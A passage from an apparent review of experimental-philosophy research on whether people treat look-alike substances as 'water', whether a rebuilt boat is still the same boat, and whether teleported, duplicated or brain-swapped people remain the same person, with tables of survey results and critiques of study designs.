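Only a quarter of people said simply, as Putnam did, that the liquid resembling water isn't water. But 79% thought that it isn't water in at least one sense, and 75% thought that it is water in at least one sense. Tobia and colleagues call this a dual-character pattern. A liking for hedged statements doesn't fully explain it, because the answer that something both is and isn't a member of the category, in different senses, was less popular for things that lacked the familiar appearance. The drop was 39 percentage points for water and 49 for gold, but only 17 for tigers.

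The stories may have encouraged the double answer, though. Each story about a look-alike ends with a scientific report that the thing belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". A reader could choose the double answer just by summarizing that report. The stories about things with different looks have no such ending, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looks.

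In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the double answer separately from 1 to 7. For the look-alikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the statement that there's a sense in which it is a member of the kind, and 4.39 for the statement that ultimately there's a sense in which it isn't. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues report that most people rated both statements at 4 or above, but this count includes anyone who was unsure and answered 4 twice. The researchers accept that strong agreement with both statements would have been better evidence for two senses.

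### Does the setting select a meaning?

When a word has two meanings, the setting often shows which one is relevant. Tobia and colleagues therefore gave 456 people the look-alike stories in different settings. In the scientific version of the water story, a university requires instructors to give chemistry students a sample of water, and an instructor brings in the liquid from Twin Earth. In the legal version, a town forbids residents to create a pool of water without approval, and a resident fills a pool with the same liquid. A third group read the stories without a particular setting.

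People agreed more that the liquid was water, the metal was gold or the animal was a tiger in the legal setting than in the scientific one. Ratings without a setting fell in between. We would expect this if each word has two meanings and people look for the relevant one. But the setting accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

The researchers then replaced Twin Earth with a more ordinary case, a salmon that a laboratory has genetically modified to grow all year round. The legal setting was now a 2% local tax on salmon, and the scientific one was a fish-science class that needed a salmon sample. People were again more willing to call the fish salmon when the question was about the tax. This held for 150 people recruited online and for 193 graduate students, most of them from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The graduate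 students spent longer on the questions and all passed the comprehension check, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

The philosopher Jussi Haukioja, in an invited comment on the work by Tobia and colleagues, offered another explanation, which is that people in both settings may have been judging what the rule ought to cover rather than what the word means. The resident who fills a pool with the liquid from Twin Earth is plainly acting against the spirit of the rule, so people may have thought that the town should treat the liquid as water, even though it isn't. The same idea could explain the chemistry class, where students who need a sample of water presumably need H₂O.

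Testing settings without rules would help. Tobia and colleagues mention a chemist who asks for a sample of water and a mother who tells her child not to play in the water, but they didn't test these. A second meaning might also have less to do with looks than they suppose. Daniel Weiskopf, who commented on the same work, noted that the look-alikes can do everything the real things do outside a laboratory. People might therefore call the look-alike liquid water because it is good for drinking and filling pools, which would fit Malt's finding that people care about what a liquid is for.

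### Evidence for a single meaning

Haukioja has since run Twin Earth experiments with Nyquist and Jylkkä. According to *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), both appearance and underlying nature matter when people classify a sample. The more similar a new sample was to familiar ones, the more readily people counted it as the same kind. Two separate meanings, each with a sharp boundary, wouldn't obviously produce such gradual judgments.

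Some of these experiments reversed Putnam's story by giving the sample the right structure but the wrong looks. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes one in which the H₂O on another planet is greenish and stays solid up to about 800°C. Haukioja and his co-authors concluded that, to count as water, a sample must have some of the familiar observable properties as well as the right structure. Devitt and Porter object that the green mineral may not have water's nature at all. A thing's nature is supposed to cause its observable properties, so a substance this different would presumably differ from water in some deeper way too. They recommend running the same kind of test with animals, since everyone knows that a tiger's environment could affect how it grows up.

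A later study, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues, 2023), found even less sign of two meanings. The researchers gave 600 people stories about look-alikes with an unfamiliar structure, and used three sets of questions. They report that the answers did not confirm the two-meanings view's predictions, but were consistent with hidden nature being the only criterion.

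Look-alikes can't show that hidden nature is sufficient, so "consistent with" is the right phrase. Someone who thinks that water must be H₂O and must also be recognizably watery would reject the liquid from Twin Earth just as firmly as someone who cares only about H₂O. The two would disagree about the green mineral, the case in which the earlier experiments suggested that appearance matters. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. The 2023 results are much harder to reconcile with those of Tobia and colleagues, who also used look-alikes.

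### How the wording changes the answer

Part of the explanation may be how Tobia and colleagues phrased the double answer. Haukioja pointed out in his comment that its two halves aren't equal. The first is only that "there's a sense in which" the liquid is water, while the second is about what it "really means to be water" and what is "ultimately" the case. Someone who thinks chemistry settles the question could choose this answer, taking the first half to mean that the liquid can be used like water. Haukioja suggested also offering the reverse answer, that there is a sense in which the liquid isn't water but ultimately it truly is.

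Other phrasings have produced quite different results. Devitt and Porter report that in a 2009 study by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, only 17% chose the option "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no".

Their own experiments show how much the format can matter. They adapted a story from Nichols and colleagues about the catoblepas, a beast that medieval scholars described as resembling a bull, with a heavy drooping head, scales and poisonous breath. In the story, historians discover that the scholars had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. The question is whether catoblepas existed.

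When 80 people wrote what textbooks should say about this, 30 implied that catoblepas were real, 23 implied that they weren't, and 27 gave answers that the researchers couldn't use. Then 78 new people each judged a single statement. Of those who read that catoblepas were real animals falsely described in the Middle Ages, 89% marked it true. Of those who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 82.5% marked that true. Average confidence in both groups was above 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. People seem to have accepted whichever statement they saw.

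Another 62 people judged the two statements one after the other. Half contradicted themselves, nearly always by calling both true. But when 40 people saw the statements together and could select either or both, only two selected both. The table compares the answers that accepted both statements with the other answers.

| Word tested | How people could accept both answers | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
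| "Water" | Choose a statement beginning "There's a sense in which" | 54% |
| An invented word (the 2009 study) | Choose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" | 17% |
| "Catoblepas" | Mark two opposed statements true, one after the other | 48% |
| "Catoblepas" | Select both statements when they appear together | 5% |

The first two rows involve different words and stories, so they aren't strictly comparable. The last two share a story, and the format seems to make a very large difference. But that comparison is imperfect too, because the last group was instructed to say which statement "is true", which suggests that only one can be.

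Some of the apparent contradictions may also be less confused than they look. One person who marked both statements true explained that the creature "as described did not exist, but was an actual animal". That is a sensible summary of the story, but the person could not express it by choosing between "true" and "false".

### Four explanations

There are now four explanations for why people seem to give both answers about Twin Earth. Tobia and colleagues favor the view that "water" has two senses, each with its own criterion. This explains why the double answer is popular and why the setting affects what people say. Devitt and Porter reply that a word has two meanings only if people regularly use it in both ways, and they see no sign that people use "water" sometimes for a substance defined by its structure and sometimes for one defined by its looks. They make an exception for chemists, who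 may well use the word differently inside and outside the laboratory. The chemists studied by Mazzuca and colleagues seem to do this.

Perhaps "water" has one sense that comes in degrees. A liquid's looks and structure would both count towards its being water, and the Twin Earth liquid would be a borderline case. This fits the ratings near the midpoint and the gradual judgments in *Reports from Twin Earth*. It can also explain why the setting affects people's answers, if they give structure more weight in a laboratory and less in a town. Tobia and colleagues compare this with "healthy". Orange juice has a lot of vitamins but also a lot of sugar, and whether we call it healthy may depend on which matters more at the time.

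Or people may think that only hidden nature makes something water, and call the liquid from Twin Earth "water" loosely because it will do the same job. Haukioja suggested this explanation, and it agrees best with the 2023 results. Tobia and colleagues doubt it because people also give double answers about value-based concepts such as "artist", where they seem to mean both halves literally. That is only an analogy, but the explanation also does not easily explain why more than a fifth of their participants said that the liquid simply is water, when they could have chosen the double answer and added that ultimately it isn't.

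Devitt and Porter suspect that many of the answers come from confusion. People had never heard of a catoblepas before the experiment, so they had to guess what the researchers meant by the word. They know the words "cat" and "water", but may be unsure how to apply them to robots from Mars and liquids from other galaxies. The salmon story is less open to this objection, and Devitt and Porter consider it the best evidence that both looks and hidden nature matter. However, it shows only that the setting affects the answer. Tobia and colleagues never asked whether the modified fish is a salmon in one sense but not in another.

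Researchers could separate the four explanations by asking the same people whether they accept double answers in several cases. Tobia and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, the case of a man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall. "Tall" has a single scale, and he is near the boundary. If people readily agree that he is tall in one sense but ultimately not tall in another, then their agreement about water doesn't show that "water" has two senses. The other items could be Haukioja's reversed statement, a rubber duck, which people presumably call a duck only loosely, and the modified salmon, a realistic case with a familiar word.

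| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Two senses | People accept the double answer for the liquid and the salmon, in either order, but rarely for the man or the rubber duck |
| One sense with degrees | People accept it for the man about as often as for the liquid |
| One sense and loose talk | People accept it for the rubber duck too, but reject the reversed statement about the liquid |
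| Confusion | People accept it for the liquid but much less often for the salmon, and often change their answers when asked again |

Testing "water" alone wouldn't settle the matter for every word. Devitt and Porter think that "predator" applies to whatever fits a description, that "echidna" depends on an animal's hidden nature or ancestry, and that "water" and "salmon" probably combine both elements in a single meaning. If they are right, the same people should give different patterns of answers to the same questions, depending on the word.

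## Is a boat still the same boat after every plank has been replaced?

People agree that a coffeepot rebuilt as a birdfeeder has become a new kind of thing, but it is less clear whether they think it is still the same object. In the experiments in Marchak's *Children's and adults' understanding of the persistence of individual artifacts*, adults and seven-year-olds judged that an animal was still the same individual after it changed kind, but neither adults nor children consistently said this about artifacts.

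Even when an artifact stays the same kind of thing, it can be hard to say whether it is still the same object. Plutarch raised this question about the ship of Theseus, whose old planks were replaced with new ones. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the problem harder by imagining that someone keeps the old planks and eventually puts them back together in the same order. There are then two ships, one repaired and one reassembled.

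The repaired ship and the ship reassembled from the old planks both have a good claim to be the original. We normally think that a thing survives repairs, and the repaired ship has kept its form without a break, which philosophers call continuity of form, so it seems to be the original. We also think that a thing survives being taken apart and put back together, and the reassembled ship has the same planks, which is continuity of matter, so it seems to be the original too. But if both were the original, they would be one and the same ship, which is impossible because they could be moored side by side.

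The philosopher Brian Smart thought the repaired ship was obviously the original. Theodore Scaltsas thought we have no rule for ranking the two criteria, because they conflict so rarely in everyday life that we haven't needed one.

### Which boat is Drifter?

In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) gave people in 22 countries and territories a version of Hobbes's story. John builds a rowboat and names it Drifter. Over thirty years he replaces every plank, keeps the old ones in his shed, and then builds a second boat from them using his old plans. Two friends who want to borrow Drifter disagree about which boat it is. Suzy says it is the repaired boat, because the new planks are just normal maintenance. Andy says it is the reassembled boat, because it has the same planks in the same arrangement. Participants had to side with Suzy or Andy and then rate their certainty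 from 0 to 100%.

After excluding 296 people who failed a comprehension question, the researchers had 2,426 answers. Overall, 64% sided with Suzy. The table shows some of the groups. The US and UK figures are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Group | People | Chose the repaired boat |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 90 | 82% |
| United States | 110 | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 136 | 57% |
| Mongolia | 77 | 50% |
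| Bedouins in Israel | 38 | 37% |
| Nasa people in Colombia | 56 | 29% |

Most people chose the repaired boat, although a few places were evenly divided. Only the Nasa clearly favored the reassembled boat, since the Bedouin sample was too small to distinguish 37% from an even split. Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies pay more attention to material. They cite earlier research in which speakers of Yucatec Maya classified objects by material and English speakers by shape. But two small groups are weak evidence for a broad claim, and classifying objects is a different task from deciding whether something is still the same object.

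Most of the disagreement was within places rather than between them. The repaired boat was the more popular answer in 19 places, and in 13 of these its share was between 60% and 70%, which leaves a large minority. The minority wasn't guessing, either. Average certainty was about 79% among those who chose the repaired boat and 79% among those who chose the reassembled one. (These averages exclude the Nasa, who used a seven-point scale and were also very sure.)

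Rose and colleagues conclude that our concept of persistence includes both criteria, and that people give them different weights. They consider the ship a genuine puzzle, but one that most people solve to their own satisfaction. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided.

### Do individuals feel torn?

Rose and colleagues used "puzzle" to mean a story that makes readers feel inclined to say two incompatible things. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues object in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* that the survey found only that people disagreed with each other, not that any individual felt torn. They compare this to the mystery of who writes the novels published under the pen name Elena Ferrante. Some people suspect one Italian writer and some suspect another, and there is evidence for both. But nobody has to believe that the two suspects are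 the same person, so the disagreement involves no contradiction.

They also think the rowboat story is a poor way to bring out the conflict. A philosophy teacher might first get students to agree that a wall is still the same wall after someone gradually replaces its bricks, and then that a watch is still the same watch after someone takes it apart, cleans it and reassembles it. The students would then hear about the ship and realize they had already accepted both principles. If people who went through these steps still confidently chose one ship, that would suggest they rank one principle above the other.

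The objection is correct about the data, since participants had to pick one boat. The certainty ratings don't help much, because a person might hesitate and then feel sure.

Dranseika, in *Two Ships of Theseus*, therefore let people say "both" or "neither". The five experiments had 542 participants in total, all English speakers from the United States or the United Kingdom. "Both" was the most common answer in every experiment, chosen by 44% to 71% of participants. Only 3% to 7% chose "neither". Participants then had to say which boat was the better candidate.

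| Story | How the "both" answer began | People | Chose the repaired boat when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends borrow Drifter for an outing | "There is a sense in which" | 100 | 66% |
| Friends borrow Drifter for a museum exhibition | "There is a sense in which" | 100 | 50% |
| Friends borrow Drifter for an outing | "I feel inclined to say" | 135 | 67% |
| Short story about a ship called Theseus | "I feel inclined to say" | 110 | 32% |
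| Short story about a ship called Theseus | "It makes sense to say" | 97 | 43% |

The experiment in the top row used the same story as the original survey. "Both" was the most popular answer at first, but when people then had to pick one boat, the result was similar to the original survey's. Those who had first answered "both" were less sure of their forced choice, with a median certainty of 65%, compared with 90% for those who had already picked one boat. The original survey may therefore have hidden a lot of conflict.

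Still, choosing "both" doesn't always mean feeling torn. Someone can calmly accept that each boat is Drifter in some sense, just as they accept that "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. The answer that began "I feel inclined to say" comes closer to what Campdelacreu and colleagues wanted to know. When the story was about an outing, 44% chose it, while 34% felt inclined to name only the repaired boat, a difference that could be due to chance. The comments suggest that some people felt torn and others didn't. One participant wrote, "this one fizzled my brain", while another could "completely get both sides" and had faced the same question about bicycles.

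The experiments also lacked a comparison like the one Tobia and colleagues used for water, where some people read about a liquid that didn't even look like water. The equivalent here could be a third boat that John builds from fresh timber to the same plans. If many people were inclined to call that one Drifter too, their willingness to say "both" would mean much less. Since all the participants were American or British, we also don't know whether the Nasa, for example, feel any conflict.

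Dranseika found no sign that people rank one criterion above the other. Among those who had said "both", 71% chose the reassembled ship after one version of the short story, but 27% chose the reassembled boat after the stories about an outing. The short story leaves out John, his friends and the remark about normal maintenance, and any of these omissions might explain the difference.

The reason for borrowing the boat may matter too. The philosopher David Wiggins had suggested that someone looking for a relic and someone looking for a working ship may pick out different things. In the museum version, which tested this idea, support for the repaired boat was 16 percentage points lower than in the outing version. These were separate experiments with 100 people each, so the comparison is only suggestive. The lower support may not just reflect people valuing old planks more in a museum, because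 Marchak found that people can separate value from identity. When a celebrity had owned an object, people thought that more of its worth survived the replacement of its parts, but they were no more likely to think that the object itself had survived.

### Is "Theseus's ship" a name or a description?

People may give some seemingly contradictory answers because "Theseus's ship" is ambiguous. It can name one particular vessel or describe any ship that Theseus owns. If he owns both the repaired ship and the reassembled one, both fit the description, so someone can call each of them "Theseus's ship" without contradiction.

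Marchak and Hall (2022), in *Children's Understanding of Proper Names and Descriptions*, tested this with 60 undergraduates and 60 children aged five and six. An experimenter showed them a toy that she owned, such as a truck. She replaced its three parts one at a time with identical parts that she also owned, then built a second truck from the original parts. Some participants had heard her call the first truck "Tommy" and others "my truck". She then asked about each truck separately.

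Adults and children usually said yes to only one truck when asked "Is this Tommy?", generally the one with the original parts, but they usually said yes to both when asked "Is this my truck?" A third group heard that the truck was "called My Truck". Adults treated this as a name and applied it to one truck, while the five- and six-year-olds still applied it to both. In a follow-up, 20 seven-year-olds answered like the adults.

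This can't explain why so many of Dranseika's participants said "both", since "Drifter" is clearly a name. Names don't always lead people to choose just one object, either. In a 2019 study, Marchak and Hall had adults read about a ship and rate, from 1 to 6, how sure they were that each resulting ship was "X". The average was higher for the ship made of old planks, which the researchers took as evidence that people apply a name to only one object. But when Dranseika looked at the 52 individual sets of answers, the largest group, 42%, leaned towards "yes" for both ships, which the averages had hidden. Another 39% leaned towards "yes" for only the ship with old planks, and 17% for only the one with new planks.

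It is harder to explain why adults almost never called both toy trucks Tommy. They may have felt little conflict because they saw little reason to call the truck with new parts Tommy. The experimenter took the original apart and rebuilt it in front of them, so there were no thirty years of use and maintenance connecting it to the truck with new parts. If so, people don't generally prefer the repaired object, even though 64% chose the repaired rowboat.

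### Does it matter which boat still works?

An object's function can also affect the answer. In *Persistence Through Function Preservation*, Rose used an earlier version of the Drifter story in which the original boat worked perfectly. One group of participants read that the repaired boat still worked perfectly, another read that the reassembled boat did, and a third read nothing about how well the boats worked. In similar stories, a scientist gradually replaced the parts of an organism or a rock that relieved his eczema. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the object with new parts is the original) to 7 (the reassembled object is the original).

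| Object | Object with new parts still works | Function not mentioned | Reassembled object still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat for an outing | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Rowboat for a portrait | 2.78 | 3.74 | 4.85 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

Rose added the portrait version because people might assume that John would lend his friends a boat that works, and so choose the working boat without thinking about identity. The ratings hardly changed in this version, where the friends only want to paint a picture of Drifter for an art class and don't need it to float.

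In another experiment, a rock produced a chemical that fed tiny worms, and someone hit it with a hammer. On a scale from 1 (destroyed) to 7 (not destroyed), people gave an average of 5.13 to a rock that the hammer had reduced to dust but that still fed the worms, and 3.53 to a rock that was only dented but no longer fed them. The wording of the question may explain the high rating for the dust. In the story, John has discovered a new kind of rock and named it Zenyte, and participants had to say whether Zenyte was destroyed. Some may have been thinking of the kind of rock, which can survive as dust just as gold does.

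That can't be the whole explanation, because function had a similar effect when the question was about "the rock John found". In that experiment, John broke a glowing rock into three pieces, and people were more likely to say the rock had survived if the pieces still glowed.

In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia found the same effect for a university, a band, a scientific paper and a hedge trimmer called Snippy. When Snippy's new owner replaced some parts and went on trimming hedges, people's agreement that the old tool still existed averaged 4.68 out of 7. When he used it in a sculpture instead, the average was 3.45. But in the sculpture version he also removed the parts needed for gardening, so the tool had lost more than its purpose. The researchers argue that the size of such changes can't explain their results, because people's judgments about purpose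 were the only direct influence on their judgments about identity in all four statistical models.

Rose concludes that people think an object survives as long as it keeps its function. He regards this belief as part of an outdated view of nature in which even rocks have purposes, so he thinks philosophers should ignore ordinary judgments about persistence.

But people may care about function because it indicates what has physically happened to the object. Zeng and Rips, in *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, tested this with objects that split into two pieces. Some objects had functions that depended on shape, such as a pole for vaulting, and others had functions that depended on material, such as a candle for burning. Students rated from 1 to 5 how likely each piece was to be the original. When the function depended on material, pieces that kept it scored 0.97 points higher than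 pieces that lost it. When the function depended on shape, the difference was only 0.41. In a second experiment, the differences were 1.65 for material and 0.74 for shape.

Where a function comes from makes a large difference, so people seem to consider more than purpose. Zeng and Rips suggest that losing a function is sometimes evidence of a deeper change. A piece of candle that won't burn must have changed in substance, whereas a piece of pole that can't be used for vaulting may just be too short. Neufeld gives a similar explanation for why people call a web-spinning bee a spider. However, whether students thought of the original as an object or a substance explained only part of the difference between the two types of function, so there may be other causes.

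If this explanation is right, Rose's argument for ignoring ordinary judgments is weaker, because treating a lost function as a sign of physical damage is not superstitious. One way to test the explanation is to imagine that a disease kills all the worms while the rock goes on producing its chemical. The rock no longer feeds anything, but nothing inside it has changed. People who care about purpose for its own sake should be less sure that the rock has survived, while people who treat function as evidence should have no doubt that it has.

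## Is a teleported or duplicated person the same person?

The two boats in the Drifter story have different claims to be the original, because one has the original boat's unbroken history and the other has its planks. Philosophers have imagined cases of fission, in which one person becomes two people with equally good claims to be the original.

Many of these cases come from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one, a man on Earth enters a "teletransporter." The machine scans his body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy with all his memories. In the branching version, the scanner leaves the man's brain and body intact, so he is still on Earth when the copy steps out on Mars. Parfit thought the copy was clearly somebody else, because the two could talk to each other and neither would feel it if the other pinched himself.

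### Why one person can't be two

Suppose that the scanner does destroy the traveller's body, and that machines build one copy on Venus and another on Mars. Call the traveller A, the man on Venus B and the man on Mars C. B and C came about in exactly the same way, so whatever makes A the same person as B should also make him the same person as C:

A = B and A = C

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rules that identity follows. It is symmetric, so if A = B, then B = A. It is also transitive, which means that if x = y and y = z, then x = z. From B = A and A = C, we therefore get:

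B = C

But identical things can't differ in any respect, and B may have a headache while C feels fine. If that makes them two people, then B ≠ C, which contradicts A = B and A = C. At least one of these three claims must be false.

The argument doesn't work for similarity. One shade of blue can look just like a second, and the second just like a third, even though we can tell the first from the third.

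Someone who says that the traveller became both men can avoid the contradiction by accepting that B = C, which means one person is in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri call the principle that forbids this the one-person-one-place rule, and many philosophers have assumed that it is part of our concept of a person. Parfit allowed something close to an exception. He imagined dividing his mind during a math exam to try two methods at once, then reuniting it to write down the answer, and he thought both streams of thought would be his. But he found it "intolerable" to say the same of two bodies that might live at opposite ends of the earth.

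### Derek visits two planets

Weaver and Turri tested the rule in six experiments with a total of 656 people. In the first experiment's story, a man named Derek presses a button on Earth. At the same instant, one figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. His house on Earth is left empty. Of the 50 people who read this story, 70% said that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. Another 50 read that only one figure arrived, on Venus, and 86% of them said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother.

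The other experiments changed the story in ways that might have made people less willing to say that Derek was in two places.

| Story | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Derek visits his wife and his mother | 70% | 56% |
| Surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies | 73% | 51% |
| Derek fetches clothes or children from two planets | 78% | 81% |
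| The same with clothes, after resting for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| The same, with weight gained or lost during the week | 77% | 88% |
| A short version with exact times | 70% | 79% |

Weaver and Turri conclude that people don't follow the one-person-one-place rule. Their last three experiments also tested whether people accept that B and C are the same person, by asking if "the same person" retrieved the shirt and the pants. Between 78% and 88% of those who read about two travellers agreed at least somewhat. Taken literally, these answers are consistent with transitivity, because they imply that B and C are one person rather than two. They also imply that Derek can weigh 195 pounds on Mars and 205 on Venus at the same moment.

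However, the stories about fetching things all end with one man on Earth, holding the shirt in one hand and the pants in the other, which makes them much more like Parfit's exam, in which the divided mind reunites. Participants may have started from the man at the end and reasoned that he must have fetched both items. Only the first two stories end with two people, and in those only about half of the participants said Derek was in both places.

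The answer options may also have raised the 70% figure. Participants who thought Derek had ceased to exist and left two equal successors had to say that "someone else" hugged both women, which makes the successors sound like strangers.

### What happens when two candidates tie?

Rips and his co-authors had already found similar answers about animals and objects. In a 2006 experiment, people considered a device that made two duplicates of an animal and destroyed the original's matter. Many said that both duplicates were the original. In 2011, Rips told people about an iceberg that broke into two. Between about a third and just over half said that both icebergs were the original, depending on the experiment.

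These answers challenge one of the main theories of how people judge identity. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if it is the earlier thing's "closest continuer", meaning that it is close enough to the original and closer than any rival. Rips explains his own version in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. The shreds of a magazine come from the magazine but probably aren't close enough to be it. The repaired and reassembled ships are both close enough, so the answer depends on which is closer.

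Under Nozick's theory, neither of two tied candidates is the original, but few people gave that answer about Derek. In the stories about fetching clothes for a reunion after a rest or a change in weight, only about 15% of people said that someone else had retrieved both items.

Rips suggested that people may take "Which is the original?" to mean "Which has what it takes to be the original?" Each iceberg would count as the original if the other had melted, so "both" is a sensible answer to the second question. More people said "both" when he emphasized each iceberg's claim to be the original, and fewer did when he emphasized the formal properties of identity. This supports his reading, although emphasizing those properties may also have shown people which answer he considered correct.

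### Dividing $100,000 between two successors

Researchers can also study whom people identify with by asking them to divide money. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked 704 Americans to imagine an accident in hyperspace that would replace them with two people. Each would have some of the participant's attributes and get the rest from a random stranger. One might have the participant's memories and friends, for example, while the other had the participant's body, personality and possessions. Participants had to divide $100,000 in compensation between the two before the split.

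Participants most often divided the money equally between the successors. They gave more to a successor who had their memories or their personality, but having their body, friends or possessions made no reliable difference. When one successor had their memories and another had their personality, more than half of participants divided the money about equally.

Participants may have divided the inheritance equally to be fair, as parents do with two children, rather than because they expected to be both successors. Some did mention fairness. Woike and colleagues therefore told 821 new participants about an inheritance that they couldn't divide. A successor with the participant's memories had about 9.5 times the odds of getting it, and one with the participant's personality had about 3.7 times the odds. The body and friends now mattered too, but each multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

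Participants also rated the statement that they would be two people after the accident. On average they rejected it, but in the first study some people strongly agreed and a larger number strongly disagreed. Participants tended to say that they would survive but would not be the same person as before. These answers could reflect Parfit's idea of survival without identity, or participants could have meant only that they would have changed, since each successor lacked some of their traits.

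### Does "both" mean both?

De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, argue that people don't really think one person can be two. In their view, people can accept only one candidate as a given person, so candidates compete. If so, making one candidate stronger or weaker should change which single candidate people choose.

In the first experiment, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them and were asked, "who do you believe is you?" In the simplest version, the original was still alive, and 87% chose the original while 13% chose both. In other versions, the scientists killed the original, or the story described waking up as the copy and feeling that you had "somehow switched bodies".

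| Change to the story | Chose the copy without the change | Chose the copy with it |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists kill the original | 15% | 24% |
| The story describes waking up as the copy | 6% | 33% |

The copy's perspective had the larger effect, but the story nearly supplies the answer with the line "You feel like you are here, in the copy's body." The second experiment helps address this worry. The original was dead in every version, and 11% chose the copy when the story left out its perspective, compared with 26% when the story only added an instruction to imagine standing in the copy's shoes. The full description raised this slightly, to 29%. It also raised the share choosing "both" from 13% to 32%, which the idea of competition doesn't obviously predict. De Freitas and Rips suggest that some of these people meant that they had been the original and were now the copy.

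In the third experiment, the original died and was then revived. While the original was dead, 32% of the 176 participants chose the copy, but only 16% did after the revival. Of the roughly 56 people who had first chosen the copy, about 23% switched to the original, as we would expect if the original was competing with the copy again. But 34% stayed with the copy, and the largest group, 41%, switched to "both", so they seem to have accepted the original without rejecting the copy.

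In the first three experiments, one candidate was the original body, so they didn't test what people think when the candidates are equal. The fourth did, using a story in which Derek vanishes from his house, and one person steps out of a teletransporter at a friend's house and another at a relative's. When asked who was Derek, 62% of participants said both. Other participants read that the two people came home that evening, and had to say who could get into bed with Derek's wife. Of these, 57% said both.

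De Freitas and Rips take the drop of five percentage points as a sign that people give up "both" when they think about its consequences. But with about 135 people in each group, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. They did find a statistically significant effect, but their method compares "both" with one of the other answers, so it doesn't show that the overall share of "both" answers fell reliably. Most people still said "both" when the consequence was about as awkward as it could be.

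In the fifth experiment, 208 people imagined that they themselves had arrived at both houses, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they existed at both houses at the same time. One group of 105 people gave an average rating of 71. The other 103 people tried to experience both houses simultaneously before giving their ratings, which averaged 78. They also chose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine.

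| What people said they imagined | Share | Average agreement that they were at both houses |
|---|---|---|
| Two consciousnesses at the same time | 26% | 71 |
| One consciousness watching a split screen | 30% | 80 |
| One consciousness flipping back and forth | 24% | 82 |
| One consciousness seeing both scenes superimposed | 19% | 82 |

Nearly three-quarters of participants couldn't imagine having two viewpoints at once, yet they agreed at least as strongly as the others that they were in both places. De Freitas and Rips conclude that the "both" answers don't come from a real sense of being two.

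The difficulty of imagining both duplicates' viewpoints at once may reveal more about imagination than about the concept of a person. Most of us probably can't imagine a friend's viewpoint and a neighbour's at the same moment either, but we easily believe that both are conscious. De Freitas and Rips accept a similar point, noting that people can believe in a fourth dimension without being able to picture it. Their experiments show that people usually pick one person when one has a better claim, but the evidence that people don't sincerely mean "both" is much weaker when the candidates are equal.

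Researchers could test this more directly by asking how many people are in Derek's house that evening, and whether the man from the friend's house is the same person as the man from the relative's. Someone who answers "one" and "yes" really believes that a person can be in two places. If someone says that both men are Derek but answers "two" and "no", they either hold contradictory beliefs or mean something weaker than identity by "is Derek".

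### Whose debt is it after a brain swap?

When two people exchange brains, one of the resulting people has the first person's brain and the other has the first person's body. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) used such cases in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* to find out which of the two a person's debts and rights go with. Philosophers since John Locke, who imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body, have often held that the person goes with the mind.

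In one experiment, Jane owes $2,000 when she and Anne crash their cars, and surgeons save both women by swapping their brains. Participants decided which bank account the money should come from. Of the 257 who thought somebody should pay, 50% took it all from the account of Jane's original body, 21% took it all from the account of the woman with Jane's brain, and the rest split it.

Protzko and colleagues tested whether people thought that Jane's mind had stayed behind in her body. They asked 1,500 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, which patient would know the bank PIN and remember the spouse's birthday. The 77% who answered both questions correctly knew that memories travel with the brain, but they still disagreed about what else travels with it.

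| Obligation or privilege | Entirely the person with the original brain | Entirely the person with the original body |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the tax fine | 35% | 26% |
| Serving the prison sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Using the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sharing a bed with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

Many of the others split the obligation or privilege between the two patients. Splitting a fine could be a compromise between assigning it by mind and assigning it by body, so it doesn't necessarily mean they thought both patients were the original person.

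The answers also depend on what is at stake. Few people would jail the original body for a crime that its new mind didn't commit, but more than twice as many would make it pay the fine. Some people may have chosen the practical solution, since a bank can check whose name is on an account much more easily than whose mind is in a body. This could also be why lawyers, accountants and bank managers favored the body more than other participants did. But even when the question was simply where the original man was, 40% of these professionals said he was in the room with his original body, compared with 32% of the others.

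People's answers about obligations tended to match their answers about identity, with moderate correlations of about 0.45. Asking who owes money or who may share a bed is therefore only a rough way to learn whether people think someone is the same person. Even people who say that a patient has become "a completely different person" generally expect the patient to repay old loans, which suggests that they often mean the patient's character has changed.

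### What would a perfect copy lack?

All these stories require people to accept that a copied body comes with a copied mind, but not everyone does. In a 2012 experiment, Bruce Hood and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. The children knew that the hamster had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. They had also whispered their names to it, shown it a picture and tickled it. After the trick, they were more likely to think that the second hamster shared the original's physical features than its memories.

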